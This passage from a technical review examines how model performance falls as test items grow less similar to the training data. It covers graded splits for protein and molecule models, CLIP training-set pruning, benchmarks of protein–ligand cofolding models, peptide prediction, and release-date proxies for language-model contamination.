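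To check this, they compared the lowest and highest mutated positions in the training set with those in the test set. If the training mutations run from position 1 to 15 and the test mutations from 10 to 23, the gaps are 9 and 8, for a total of 17. Among splits with a parameter of 0.9, the CNN did worse when this total was larger (correlation −0.51), but ESM2 didn't. This may be because the CNN processes 12 positions at a time and ESM2 processes 512. The CNN's performance therefore depended on more than whether test samples shared mutations with the training set, which a single split at each parameter value would not have shown.

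### Five datasets behind a correlation of 0.9

ESM2 was pretrained on UniRef50, a collection of more than 60 million clusters of protein sequences. Splitting the task data does not remove similar proteins from the pretraining data. Ektefaie and colleagues therefore counted the UniRef50 clusters that resembled the proteins in each task, and found that ESM2 did better on tasks with more of them. The rank correlation between cluster count and performance was 0.9 (P = 1.4 × 10⁻²⁷), where 1 means that both rank the tasks in the same order and 0 means that the orders are unrelated.

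The correlation rests on five tasks: resistance to three tuberculosis drugs, the brightness of a fluorescent protein, and the escape of the COVID-19 virus from antibodies. Each task has only one value for its similarity to UniRef50, even if it contains thousands of mutants. Five items can be ordered in 120 ways, and 5 of those orders have a correlation of at least 0.9 with a fixed list. Unrelated lists would therefore correlate this strongly about 4% of the time, or 8% counting equally strong negative correlations. Even a perfect match has a probability of 1 in 120, so the reported P-value can't come from five independent points.

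The tasks also use different scoring scales. The three tuberculosis tasks use AUROC, where guessing scores 0.5, and the other two use rank correlation, where guessing scores 0. A model that learned nothing would therefore score higher on the tuberculosis tasks. ESM2's areas ranged from 0.91 for rifampicin to 0.26 for the virus, and some of that range comes from the difference in scale.

Ektefaie and colleagues found the same correlation of 0.9 (P = 0.04) for four other protein models, this time on five datasets from a single benchmark. This is better evidence, but the four models share the same five datasets, so their results aren't independent. Overlap with pretraining data probably helps these models, but ten datasets, in two groups of five, are too few to say how much.

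### Varying the cut-off instead of the overlap

Fernández-Díaz, Hoang and colleagues (2025) developed a different way of grading splits in *A New Framework for Evaluating Model Out-of-Distribution Generalisation for the Biochemical Domain*. For each of several similarity thresholds, they divide the data so that no test item's similarity to any training item exceeds the threshold. They retrain the model on each split and plot its score against the threshold. They call this plot the GOOD curve.

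Their partitioning algorithm, CCPart, also starts with a graph, joining every pair of items whose similarity is above the threshold. It then finds the connected components, which are groups of items linked directly or through other items. It fills the test set with the smallest groups until the set holds about 20% of the data, and the larger groups become the training set. In the five-sample example, one group is A, B and C and the other is D and E, so D and E would be the test set. CCPart keeps all five samples, whereas SPECTRA with a parameter of 1 would keep two or three.

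Chaining limits how far the similarity threshold can be lowered. If examples A and C both resemble B, all three go in the same group, even if A and C don't resemble each other. As the threshold falls, groups merge until one contains nearly all the data and too little is left for a test set.

To summarise the curve, Fernández-Díaz and colleagues use the deployment mix. They take a library of items that the model will have to handle, find each item's similarity to its nearest training item, and work out what share of the library belongs with each threshold. If s₁, s₂ and so on are the scores at the thresholds and w₁, w₂ and so on are the shares, then

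AU-GOOD = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + …

Here is an invented example with one model and two libraries.

| | Threshold 0.3 | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.7 | Threshold 0.9 | AU-GOOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's score | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.85 | |
| Share of library 1 | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 0.65 |
| Share of library 2 | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 0.75 |

A third library would need only a new row of shares, with no retraining. Which of two models is better can also depend on the library, as it did for models A and B in the first section.

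In one of their tests, on whether chemicals cause mutations in bacteria, a nearest-neighbour model did worse than others on unfamiliar molecules. It still came second of four overall, scoring 0.89 against 0.90 for a random forest, because most of the library of known drugs resembled the training molecules. The weighting doesn't always matter. In their comparison of eight protein language models on predicting the temperature at which an enzyme works best, the models ranked the same for proteins from humans, yeast, bacteria and a virus.

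Fernández-Díaz and colleagues list three differences from SPECTRA:

- SPECTRA fixes the similarity cut-off and varies the share of test items that have a similar training item. AU-GOOD keeps that share at zero and varies the cut-off.
- SPECTRA takes it for granted that the chosen similarity function is relevant to the task. AU-GOOD includes a check.
- SPECTRA doesn't estimate performance for a particular deployment mix.

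The contrast over checking is a little overstated, because Ektefaie and colleagues do check their definition of similarity. They take large variation between splits, or a score that rises as overlap falls, as a sign that the definition has missed something. They found the effect of mutation position this way.

The deployment weighting is an advance, but it only approximates performance in use. The test set for a threshold of 0.7 contains items at every similarity up to 0.7, but its score is used for library items with similarities close to 0.7. If performance falls with distance, the score is too low for those items. The formula is also exact only for scores that are averages over items, such as accuracy. Fernández-Díaz and colleagues use rank correlation for some tasks, and a model can have a correlation of 0.6 within each band whether or not it correctly ranks molecules from different bands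 against each other. They acknowledge that they had no follow-up experiments to check their estimates against.

### Choosing the similarity function by its curve

Fernández-Díaz and colleagues tried more than a dozen similarity functions on six datasets of drug properties, and the curves had quite different shapes. They propose first choosing the functions with the widest dynamic range, the span of thresholds that leave a large enough test set. Among those, they choose the function with the highest monotonicity, the rank correlation between threshold and score. It is 1 if the score rises every time the threshold does.

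| Dataset | Chosen function | Dynamic range | Monotonicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutations in bacteria (Ames test) | Atom-pair fingerprint | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| Liver injury | Atom-pair fingerprint | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Passage through an artificial membrane | Molformer embedding | 0.80 | 0.13 |
| Passage through a layer of gut cells | Molformer embedding | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| Half-life in the body | Lipinski descriptors | 0.60 | 0.46 |
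| Acute toxicity | Atom-pair fingerprint | 0.70 | 0.94 |

This rule partly creates the slope seen in the curve. Suppose performance were unrelated to similarity, and each curve had ten points that varied independently. The monotonicity of any one function would average 0, with a standard deviation of 0.33. The best of five functions would average about 0.4, and the best of fifteen more than 0.5. Neighbouring points on a real GOOD curve share many test items, so chance trends would be even more common. Selection alone could produce a monotonicity of about 0.46, the value for half-life.

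The 0.94 for acute toxicity is much harder to explain away. No function gave the membrane dataset a convincing slope, which is also reassuring because it suggests that the search can't create one in every dataset. Monotonicity also doesn't measure steepness. A curve that rises from 0.80 to 0.81 without a dip has the same monotonicity as one that rises from 0.50 to 0.90 without a dip, so the selection favours a consistent direction more than a large change.

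The rule has a larger problem with models that generalise well. Such a model would have a flat curve, so its monotonicity would be close to 0, and Fernández-Díaz and colleagues would conclude that the similarity function was unsuitable or the data faulty. They left the membrane dataset out of their later comparisons for this reason. Reimer and colleagues describe the same circularity in judging a split's difficulty by how badly models do on it. If a model performs well, the split counts as easy, so no model can ever pass a difficult one.

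The selection would do less harm if researchers chose the function with one model and reported curves for others, or chose it on half of the molecules and drew the curve from the other half. They could also show the curves for all the functions they tried. If the curve for acute toxicity is steep under most of them, the choice of function hardly matters.

### Running out of distant molecules

In *Decomposing the Generalization Gap in PROTAC Activity Prediction*, Klamt, Nejdl and Tang (2026) drew a similar curve for PROTACs, experimental drugs that cause a cell to destroy a chosen protein. Their dataset contains 10,748 measurements on 173 target proteins. They set six ceilings on the Tanimoto similarity between any test molecule and any training molecule. For each ceiling, they made training and test sets that met it, then trained and tested a random forest.

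| Highest similarity allowed | AUROC | Fall from the row above | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.898 | – | 0.001 |
| 0.90 | 0.887 | 0.011 | 0.003 |
| 0.80 | 0.826 | 0.061 | 0.004 |
| 0.70 | 0.768 | 0.058 | 0.016 |
| 0.60 | 0.744 | 0.024 | 0.023 |
| 0.50 | 0.652 | 0.092 | 0.039 |

The score fell at every step, by 0.246 in total. A random split gave 0.902, almost the same score as the mildest ceiling. A scaffold split gave 0.897, so it would have added very little information.

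The curve stops at 0.50 because there was almost no test data beyond it. A typical test fold had between zero and four molecules with a nearest training similarity below 0.4. These were often all active or all inactive, and AUROC can't be calculated without both. The standard deviation had already grown from 0.001 to 0.039 by the last point. Klamt and colleagues report an area of 0.790 and warn readers not to compare it with areas over a full range from 0 to 1. A chemist designing molecules unlike any in the dataset would need the missing part of the curve, and could only guess at it by extrapolating.

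Klamt and colleagues also tested the random forest on one target protein at a time, after removing all measurements on that protein from the training set. This gave an AUROC of 0.668. They write that this is lower than the last point on the curve, but that point is 0.652. The two numbers aren't comparable anyway, because 0.668 is an average of separate AUROCs for each protein. A random split gives 0.755 when scored that way and 0.902 when all the molecules are pooled. The pooled score is higher because it also rewards predicting which proteins are easy to destroy. The curve starts close to the pooled figure, so its fall may partly reflect worse predictions of which proteins those are.

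Differences between laboratories can also lower the score. Klamt and colleagues compared splits on 36 proteins with several publications each. The score was 0.802 in a random split, 0.678 when they held out one publication's measurements, and 0.653 when they held out the whole protein. They attribute most of the drop to laboratories getting different results, which typically differed 3.7-fold for the same compound. But a publication usually covers its own series of related molecules, so holding one out also increases the chemical distance from the training data, and the comparison can't fully separate the two effects.

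### A comparison where similarity hardly mattered

Tan and Grellois (2026) found a much weaker link in *Enhancing Automated Machine Learning via Homogeneous Train–Test Splitting Methods*. They split 15 standard datasets in six ways and scored how similar each training set was to its test set, from 0 to 100%. Average similarity ranged from 6.9% for the Kennard–Stone method to 89.0% for one of their own methods, while the average F1-scores for those two methods were 0.865 and 0.874. They describe the trend across all the splits as positive but weak.

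Kennard–Stone splits lowered scores on some datasets and raised them on others. On brain recordings, where the task is to tell whether a person's eyes are open, the F1-score fell from 0.965 with a random split to 0.701 with Kennard–Stone. On records of patients with heart failure, it rose from 0.760 to 0.887.

These results conflict less with the molecular curves than they seem to, because Tan and Grellois used a different kind of measure. Their main score is based on maximum mean discrepancy, which compares whole sets. Kennard–Stone chooses training items that are as far apart as possible and leaves the items between them for testing. The two sets then have very different distributions, but a typical test item may have training items all around it, so the test set could be closer to the training data than a random one when measured by nearest neighbour.

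Their score also reflects how easily a statistical test can detect a difference, rather than the size of that difference. It is 100% × e^(−z), where z is the number of standard deviations by which the observed discrepancy exceeds the average for shuffled data. At z = 3 the similarity is 5%, and with enough data even a trivial difference can produce a z that high.

The experiment was small in other respects. Tan and Grellois used one random seed, and their software chose the best of eight kinds of model for every split, so the model could change with the data. On the iris dataset, the score was 100% on the random split and 91.1% on their own, more similar split, a difference of four of the 45 test flowers. The study is good evidence against using whole-set similarity to predict scores, but it provides little evidence about distance to the nearest training item.

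### What else changes from split to split

Performance can fall across graded splits for reasons other than distance, because each split has different test items. SPECTRA is most likely to remove samples that resemble many others. In the group where B resembles both A and C, a parameter of 1 keeps B only if it comes first of the three, which happens one time in three, while A and C are each kept two times in three. As the parameter rises, unusual samples make up more of the remaining data. CCPart also selects for unusual samples, because it puts the smallest groups in the test set. Such samples may be hard to predict even for a model trained on similar ones, in which case the curve would reflect difficulty as well as distance.

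The balance of positive and negative molecules can also differ between the training and test sets. The membrane dataset contains 1,739 molecules that pass through and 295 that don't, so about 15% are negative. In most of the splits that Fernández-Díaz and colleagues made, roughly 200 of the negatives ended up in the test set, so about half of the test molecules were negative, compared with 6% of the training molecules. That difference alone could lower or distort the score at any threshold.

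With SPECTRA, the training set also shrinks as the parameter rises, and a model usually does worse with fewer examples even if the test items are no further away. Reimer and colleagues report that on small datasets, or those with very similar molecules, the method could run out of molecules before the parameter reached 1. When they trained a neural network, they left out splits in which the validation set, a tenth of the data, had fewer than two molecules. Fernández-Díaz and colleagues designed CCPart to avoid this shrinkage by keeping every item. Another solution is to train a second model for each split, on a random selection of the same size as the split's training set, and report the difference in performance between the two models.

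### Keeping the test set and pruning the training data

Researchers can keep the test set fixed and remove its near neighbours from the training data. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues did this in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) with CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions. CLIP is unusually good at recognising objects in sketches and paintings. Developers had called such test images out-of-distribution because they look unlike the photographs in ImageNet, on which earlier models were trained. But CLIP learned from LAION-400M, a set of about 400 million web images that includes plenty of sketches.

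Mayilvahanan and colleagues first looked at a model trained on LAION. It correctly classified 35% of test sketches whose nearest training image had a similarity of 0.38, and up to 69% of those with a duplicate in the training set. This doesn't prove that the duplicates helped, because sketches that people copy online may also be clear and typical.

They then removed 50, 100 or 150 million images from a reduced training set of 199 million and retrained the model. For each number, they compared removing the images most similar to the test set, the least similar ones, and a random selection. Removing the most similar images lowered accuracy much faster than removing as many at random, and removing the least similar ones had comparatively little effect. The test images and the size of the training set were the same in each comparison, so neither can explain the difference.

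Their main experiment was more selective. For each test image, they found the most similar image in ImageNet and removed every LAION image that was more similar to the test image than that one. Afterwards, the LAION training set was no closer to the test images than ImageNet was. For a test set of sketches, this removed 8.3 million images, about 4% of the total.

Pruning lowered accuracy on the sketches from 50.2% to 44.8%, and on a test set of paintings, toys and other renditions from 72.9% to 69.5%. On the four other test sets, which consist of photographs, it changed accuracy by less than 1% in relative terms. A model trained only on ImageNet, with the same accuracy on ordinary photographs as the pruned CLIP, would be expected to get about 14% of the sketches right. CLIP's advantage on sketches was therefore about 36 points before pruning and 31 after, so the very similar images accounted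 for roughly 15% of the original advantage.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues conclude that similarity to the test set isn't the main reason for CLIP's performance. That is right if similarity means that a test image has an unusually close neighbour in the training data. Their procedure removed sketches of dogs that closely resembled a test sketch of a dog, but it left many sketches of cats, chairs and other things, from which CLIP could still learn how sketches depict objects.

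*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) followed this up by using a classifier to separate renditions from natural images and build a training set of 57 million natural images. CLIP models trained only on those images did significantly worse on renditions. The paper attributes CLIP's original success to the renditions in its training data. Together, the two studies suggest that a model's performance on an item can depend on many training items at a moderate distance. A curve based only on the nearest neighbour would not show this.

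Pruning the neighbours of the sketches from the training set also lowered accuracy on the other renditions, to 69.4%, because the two test sets overlap in style. The similarity scores came from a larger CLIP model, so they may miss some of the same similarities that the tested model misses. Each test set also needs its own pruned training set, so results for one can't simply be reused for another.

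The main obstacle is the computing time that retraining takes. Each CLIP model took several days on a machine with eight high-end processors, and Mayilvahanan and colleagues had to halve the training data first to make the experiments practical. If one training run takes three days, the 63 runs in a SPECTRA curve would take more than six months on the same machine. Ektefaie and colleagues argue that evaluation should get as much computing power as training. Retraining dozens of times is feasible for a random forest on 10,000 molecules, but few developers would do it with a large model to draw one curve.

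## Sorting a fixed model's test results by distance

Another design takes much less computation because it uses a single trained model. Researchers measure how far each item in a test set lies from the training data, group the items by that distance and calculate the model's score for each group. People who didn't build the model can do this years later if they know what data it was trained on. Some results in earlier sections came from this method, including Barz and Denzler's error rate for duplicates and Bonnasse-Gahot's finding that distance to the nearest training image predicts whether a small classifier is right.

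The drawback is that researchers don't control which test items are distant or how many there are. In the pruning experiment with CLIP, the test images stayed the same, but in a sorted test set the near and far groups contain different items, and the far ones may also be harder.

### How a small molecule sits in a protein

Most drugs work by attaching to a protein. A small molecule that attaches to a protein is a ligand, the cavity it occupies is a pocket, and its position and shape in the pocket are its pose. The protein and ligand together form a complex. Cofolding models predict the protein's shape and the ligand's pose together, from the protein's sequence and the ligand's chemical structure. The best known is Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 3. The training data for these models comes mainly from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of measured structures, so outsiders can compare any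 test complex with it.

Developers usually test cofolding models on complexes that entered the archive after the training cutoff, the last date covered by the training data. However, these complexes aren't necessarily new. Walters points out in *Three Papers Demonstrating That Cofolding Still Has a Ways to Go* that crystallographers often deposit structures that closely match earlier ones. He shows eight complexes from PoseBusters, a popular test set, that are nearly identical to structures from before 2021.

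Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods*, built a test set called Runs N' Poses to deal with this. It contains 2,600 complexes that entered the archive between October 2021 and January 2025, after the cutoff for four models: AlphaFold 3, Chai-1, Protenix and Boltz-1. To compare a test complex with a training complex, they multiply two numbers:

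similarity = pocket coverage × SuCOS × 100

Pocket coverage is the share of amino acids around the test ligand that line up with amino acids around the training ligand. SuCOS measures how well the two ligands, in the shapes they take when attached, overlap in volume and in the placement of their chemical features. Both run from 0 to 1, and the similarity is their product times 100. A coverage of 0.9 and a SuCOS of 0.5 give a similarity of 45. A ligand almost identical to a known one, but in a mostly different pocket, might have a coverage of 0.2 and a SuCOS of 0.95, which gives 19. Each test complex's score is its highest similarity to any training complex.

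A prediction counts as a success if the ligand's atoms are, as a root-mean-square average, within 2 ångströms (two ten-billionths of a metre) of their measured positions and the distances between ligand and protein atoms are accurate. For all four models, the success rate fell as similarity fell. Walters describes the decline as almost linear, and notes that below a similarity of about 80 the models do noticeably worse than the 80–90% success rate most cofolding papers report.

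Škrinjar and colleagues checked whether a few heavily studied proteins had produced the trend. One group of similar complexes contains 171 structures of a single coronavirus enzyme. Success still fell with distance when they kept only one complex from each group, which left 789. It also fell when they dropped the second test and judged only the positions of the ligand's atoms, and even when they scored only the best of the 25 candidate poses each model had generated per complex. For many distant complexes, then, none of a model's 25 poses was correct.

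Among successful predictions, the share that also passed physical plausibility checks hardly changed with distance. It was 67% below a similarity of 50 and 72% above it, a difference within the margin of error. Readers who saw only this measure would think the models handled unfamiliar complexes well.

### Few complexes at the far end

About 75% of the ligands in Runs N' Poses have a similarity above 50. In PoseBusters, 87% of the complexes do, which helps explain why models score so well on it. A model that succeeded on 80% of complexes above 50 and 40% of those below would score about 75% on PoseBusters, 70% on Runs N' Poses, and 48% in a drug project where only a fifth of the complexes were above 50.

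The version of *Runs N' Poses* on Polaris, a site that hosts benchmarks, leaves out the most common kinds of ligand and has 2,073 complexes. Only 76 have a similarity below 20, compared with 477 above 80. With 76 complexes, the standard error of a success rate can reach 5.7 percentage points, so the curve is least certain at low similarity, the range that would most interest a chemist working on a new kind of target.

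This problem will get worse as the archive grows, because newer models train on more of it and fewer new complexes are far from everything already there. Škrinjar and colleagues found markedly fewer distant complexes in the part of their test set released after mid-2023. To build a test set with many distant complexes, researchers would have to look for them deliberately.

The common ligands that Polaris leaves out also affect the shape of the curve. They include cofactors (helper molecules that many proteins use) and close relatives of amino acids and of the building blocks of DNA. Each has more than 100 close analogues in the training data, in many different pockets. These ligands account for most of the successes at low similarity, and without them the decline is closer to a straight line. A complex can therefore be far from every training complex even though the model was trained on its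 ligand hundreds of times, which the nearest-neighbour rule doesn't measure.

### Whether the distant complexes are harder

To check whether the complexes less similar to the training data were also harder in themselves, Škrinjar and colleagues ran the same complexes through Glide, a docking program. Docking programs try many positions for a ligand in a given protein structure and score each by how well the two fit together. The researchers gave Glide the protein's measured shape, with the ligand removed, and the location of the pocket. With this information, Glide did about equally well at every level of similarity, so the distant ligands aren't harder to place once the protein's shape is known.

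This is a strong control because the items are the same and only the method differs. But Glide was given the protein's measured shape, which AlphaFold 3 has to predict. With AlphaFold 3's predicted shape instead, Glide's success also fell with distance. Either AlphaFold 3 is worse at predicting the shape of pockets that hold unfamiliar ligands, or those pockets change shape more when a ligand attaches, which would make them harder for any model. The docking results fit both explanations.

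Another comparison helps interpret the near end of the curve. For each test complex, the researchers took the most similar training complex, modelled the new protein on the old one, and laid the new ligand over the old ligand. At high similarity, this copying performed nearly as well as AlphaFold 3, especially when they scored only the positions of the ligand's atoms. A correct prediction for a complex very similar to one in the training data is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned anything beyond copying.

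The copying method had an unfair advantage because the researchers used the measured structure of the test complex to find the best training complex to copy. But it also produced no output for 19.5% of complexes with similarity below 40, compared with 3.9% of those above 70. The researchers counted missing outputs as failures, which accounts for some of the method's decline at low similarity.

### A distance that requires the answer

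SuCOS compares ligands in the shapes they take inside the protein, so calculating it requires the test ligand's measured pose, which is what the model is supposed to predict. A chemist with a new molecule therefore can't place it on the Runs N' Poses curve until someone has solved the structure, when the prediction is no longer needed.

A complex counts as near if its answer resembles one in the training data, so a model that simply repeated the closest training answer would do well on near complexes almost by definition. The slope against this distance is therefore well suited to detecting memorisation, which is how Škrinjar and colleagues use it, but less suited to predicting how a model will do on a molecule whose pose is unknown.

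Developers more often use measures that need only the inputs, such as protein sequence identity and the Tanimoto similarity of ligand fingerprints. Škrinjar and colleagues found that both tend to rise with their own measure but vary widely at any given value of it. Developers commonly treat a complex as new if its protein shares less than 40% of its sequence with any training protein, or if its ligand's fingerprint similarity is below 85%. The paper shows a complex that passes both tests even though its pose and pocket are very similar to those of a training complex.

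### What more training data changed

Boltz-2, the successor to Boltz-1, has a training cutoff of June 2023 and was trained on more than 25,000 additional archive entries. Škrinjar and colleagues tested both models on complexes released after that date. They measured how far each complex was from each model's own training data, so the same complex could be further from Boltz-1's than from Boltz-2's. With the extra data, more complexes counted as near to Boltz-2's training set, but its success rate at a given similarity was not discernibly better.

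These results could also help separate distance from difficulty. Some complexes are much closer to the second model's training data than to the first's, while others are about as far from both. If distance matters in itself, success should have risen mainly on the complexes that became closer, and any rise on the others would show how much came from other changes to the model. Škrinjar and colleagues report success by similarity group but don't make this comparison. It would come close to the pruning experiment with CLIP without requiring anyone to train a model.

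Newer models show the same decline. *We Still Haven't Found What We're Looking For*, by Walters, reproduces the developers' results on Runs N' Poses for PEARL and a preview of OpenFold3. PEARL is a private model trained partly on artificial data based on physics, and OpenFold3 is an open reconstruction of AlphaFold 3. PEARL improved on earlier models, but its success rate still dropped sharply for pockets and ligands unlike those in the training set.

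The test complexes may not have been completely separate from AlphaFold 3's development. A public review of the 2025 preprint, *Have protein-ligand cofolding methods moved beyond memorisation?*, notes that AlphaFold 3's developers chose between versions of the model using structures from late 2021 to early 2023, the same period that Runs N' Poses covers. Choosing a version gives the model far less information than training on a structure does, but it still allows data from after the training cutoff to influence the model.

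### Hundreds of ligands for one protein

Kim, Correy and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes*, found almost no effect of distance. They had 551 unpublished measured structures from years of designing molecules to block Mac1, a macrodomain that forms part of a coronavirus protein. They used the 489 that were clear enough to check predictions against.

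AlphaFold 3 and Chai-1 each placed about 70% of the ligands within 2 ångströms of the measured pose. Boltz-2 placed 53%, and DOCK3.7, a docking program given the protein's shape from one earlier complex, placed 40%. For each ligand, the researchers then found the most similar one that was public before the training cutoff, using both Tanimoto similarity and the largest piece of structure that two molecules share. Neither measure correlated meaningfully with the size of AlphaFold 3's error.

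Many of the ligands looked new by the first measure, Tanimoto similarity to the closest earlier ligand. Their values clustered around 0.2 and 0.35, and Kim and colleagues put the typical value for unrelated molecules at about 0.25. The model still predicted two ligands to within 1 ångström even though they lacked the most common core structure in the set and resembled nothing in the training data by either measure.

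The two studies appear to disagree. Both tested AlphaFold 3 and Chai-1 on complexes from after the training cutoff, but success fell steadily with distance in one and hardly depended on it in the other.

### Whether the familiar pocket explains the difference

The obvious explanation is that Kim and colleagues measured similarity only for the ligands. All 489 attach to the same pocket of the same protein, and as many as 326 of the team's earlier Mac1 ligands were public before the cutoffs. The figure for AlphaFold 3 may be lower, since its cutoff is almost two years earlier than Boltz-2's. Even so, this is an unusual amount of data on one protein, as Walters notes that the archive usually has only a few ligand structures per protein. Pocket coverage in the Runs N' Poses measure would be close to 1 for every Mac1 ligand, and a molecule with an unfamiliar fingerprint could still have a high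 similarity overall.

Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the earlier structures may have inflated the success rates. A reviewer of their preprint had also objected that comparing ligands in these two ways could not settle whether the models relied on memorisation. The team responded by comparing its ligands with all those in the archive. This satisfied the reviewer, but the comparison still did not include the pocket.

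However, a familiar pocket can't be the whole explanation, because many failures in Runs N' Poses were in familiar pockets too. Among complexes with a similarity between 30 and 40, the protein shared on average more than 60% of its sequence and more than 80% of its pocket with the closest training complex. The models usually found the right pocket but misplaced the ligand. Škrinjar and colleagues therefore suspect that the models struggle with unfamiliar poses within familiar pockets.

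A better explanation may be that the Mac1 poses were familiar too. The ligands compete with the same natural molecule for the same site and repeat a few interactions with that site. Nearly all of them fall into four families when grouped by shared structure. Kim and colleagues suggested in their reply to the reviewers that the models may rely on such recurring interactions instead of modelling the physics of the whole complex. Two molecules with quite different fingerprints can still sit in the same position, so a fingerprint would give a large distance where SuCOS gave a small one.

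The predicted protein shapes support this. For 20 ligands, a loop of Mac1 moves by about 8 ångströms to make room. AlphaFold 3 predicted none of these movements and only 4 of 19 cases of a smaller twist in the pocket. Yet it often placed the ligand correctly even when it got the pocket's shape wrong. *Benchmarking Protein–Ligand Cofolding Models* (Obendorf, Doering and colleagues, 2026) reports the same mismatch between accuracy on ligand placement and accuracy on protein shape in two other large families of drug targets, kinases and G protein-coupled receptors.

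In an experiment Walters describes, Masters and colleagues tested the reliance on familiar patterns more directly. They altered the sequences of three proteins to remove the amino acids touching the ligand or to crowd the pocket with bulkier ones, then used AlphaFold 3 to predict where the ligand would go. The predictions mostly kept the ligand near its original position. In a protein that holds ATP, which supplies cells with energy, replacing the surrounding amino acids with glycine, the smallest one, increased the predicted ligand's distance from the measured pose only from 1.1 to 2.0 ångströms. The test was preliminary because it covered only three proteins, but it shows that a model can place a ligand without relying on the contacts that hold it there.

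Boltz-2 did worse than AlphaFold 3, even though its later training cutoff gave it the chance to learn from more Mac1 complexes. If familiarity alone explained performance, Boltz-2 should have done better. The two models differ in other ways, so this is weak evidence against that explanation. The relationship may also have looked flat because few of the ligands had a Tanimoto similarity above 0.4. That left the near end of the curve almost empty, and a real slope is hard to detect over such a narrow range.

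The evidence is therefore consistent with this reconciliation but doesn't establish it. The simplest test would be to calculate the Runs N' Poses similarity for the 489 Mac1 complexes. If most of them are above 50, a success rate of about 70% might be roughly what the Runs N' Poses curve predicts, and the studies would agree. If many are below 30, the studies do conflict. Retraining a model without any Mac1 structures would be more decisive but take far more compute.

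Results from other single proteins would also help, particularly proteins with few earlier ligands. *Zero-shot Pearl System Surpasses All Cofolding Models on OpenBind* (Genesis Molecular AI, 2026) describes a public set of 802 complexes with one enzyme from another virus, which could serve as a second case.

Kim and colleagues also tested three proteins whose ligands were less like anything in the archive, with average Tanimoto similarities between 0.11 and 0.19. For these proteins, the task was to separate molecules that attach to the protein from ones that don't, using AlphaFold 3's confidence in its predicted pose. The AUROC was 0.61, 0.56 and 0.46, where guessing gives 0.5. These results don't belong on the Mac1 curve, because the task changed along with the distance. AlphaFold 3's confidence estimates how accurate a pose is, and a model could place every true ligand correctly and still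 assign high confidence to molecules that don't attach.

### Training complexes that models get wrong

A model can also fail on items at a distance of zero. Some proteins have a main pocket, where their natural partner attaches, and a second pocket, called an allosteric site. Walters describes a study by Nittinger and colleagues of 16 proteins with measured structures for a ligand in each pocket. He repeated it with Boltz-1, which placed most of the main-pocket ligands correctly but misplaced most of the allosteric ones by more than 10 ångströms, often putting them in the main pocket. He later got similar results with Boltz-2.

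All of these structures were public before 2021, so they were probably in the training data. The nearest-neighbour rule would then put every test complex at a distance of zero. Nittinger and colleagues point out that most archive structures of these proteins have a ligand in the main pocket, and Walters suggests that these many examples may have outweighed the few with a ligand elsewhere. Averaging over several neighbours would probably work better here, because a complex would no longer count as familiar if its other close relatives all had the ligand in a different place.

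### Peptides sorted by their closest relative

Studies rarely apply both sorting and retraining to the same data, so it is hard to know whether the two methods would agree. Lavertu, Côté and colleagues (2026), in *Refnd*, did both with antimicrobial peptides, short chains of amino acids that kill microbes or stop them growing. Their dataset has 11,059 peptides, and the task is to predict the lowest concentration of each that stops the bacterium *E. coli* from growing. They converted each peptide into an embedding with a protein language model, which they left unchanged, then trained a linear model and a small neural network on the embeddings.

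The peptides were first divided at random into training and test sets, and the test peptides were sorted by sequence identity to their closest training peptide. The scores are correlations between predicted and measured values, on a logarithmic scale.

| Closest training peptide | Test peptides | Linear model | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 50% identical | 231 | 0.448 | 0.498 |
| At least 80% identical | 1,494 | 0.631 | 0.729 |

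Near peptides outnumbered far ones by more than six to one, so the overall correlation on random splits (0.664 on average for the network) mostly reflects performance on peptides with a close relative in the training set. The network's lead over the linear model was about twice as large for near peptides (0.098) as for far ones (0.050). The paper's conclusion gives a wider contrast, 0.77 against 0.42, which doesn't match its results table.

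Lavertu and colleagues then used their splitting software, Refnd, to make ten pairs of training and test sets with very few pairs above 50% identity, and retrained both models on each split. For this dataset, the results were similar to those from sorting one test set. The network's correlation averaged 0.505, compared with 0.498 from sorting, and the linear model's averaged 0.516, compared with 0.448. The gap for the linear model may be chance, since a correlation based on 231 peptides has a standard error of about 0.05.

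Neither result shows that predictions for distant peptides have larger errors, because a correlation depends on both the size of the errors and how much the true values vary. If the network's typical error were 0.5 in both groups, and the measured values had a standard deviation of 0.73 among near peptides and 0.58 among far ones, the correlations would be about 0.73 and 0.50 even though the predictions were equally accurate. Lavertu and colleagues report only correlations for the two groups. The average error in each group would show whether the network is less accurate on distant peptides or whether those peptides just vary less in strength.

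## Language models whose training data cannot be inspected

Lavertu and colleagues could find the closest training peptide for every test peptide because they had all 11,059 peptides. Outsiders can't do this for the leading language models. Most developers don't publish their training data, as Zhang, Dev and colleagues note in *Test of Time* (2025), although some publish the finished model.

Developers train these models in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text, called a corpus. In fine-tuning, it learns from smaller sets of examples, such as questions paired with good answers. Outsiders usually have no access to the data used in either stage.

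Researchers who cannot inspect a model's training data can use a proxy, something they can observe and expect to vary with distance from that data. They can also study models whose training text is public, such as OLMo, a family of language models from the Allen Institute for AI, and use them to check how well a proxy works.

### Release dates and training cutoffs

The easiest proxy to obtain is the date a test item became public. Researchers compare the model's accuracy on items made public before and after its training cutoff. Many treat lower accuracy on the later items as a sign that the model trained on the earlier ones.

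Studies differ widely in how much performance changes after a model's training cutoff. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026), models with enough pre-cutoff forecasting questions for a comparison were 5 to 26 percentage points more accurate on events that resolved before their cutoff than on later ones. In *LiveMedBench* (2026), 32 of 38 models did worse on medical cases from after their cutoff than on the full set, but the largest drop was only about 4%. In *ORQA* (2026), a test of professional knowledge, 14 of 15 models did at least as well on post-cutoff items as on earlier ones, although GPT-5.4 had only three post-cutoff items.

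The forecasting result is the easiest to explain, because a model trained on news reports of an event may have learned how it turned out. *LiveMedBench* points out that in medicine, a model can also do worse on recent cases because its knowledge is out of date.

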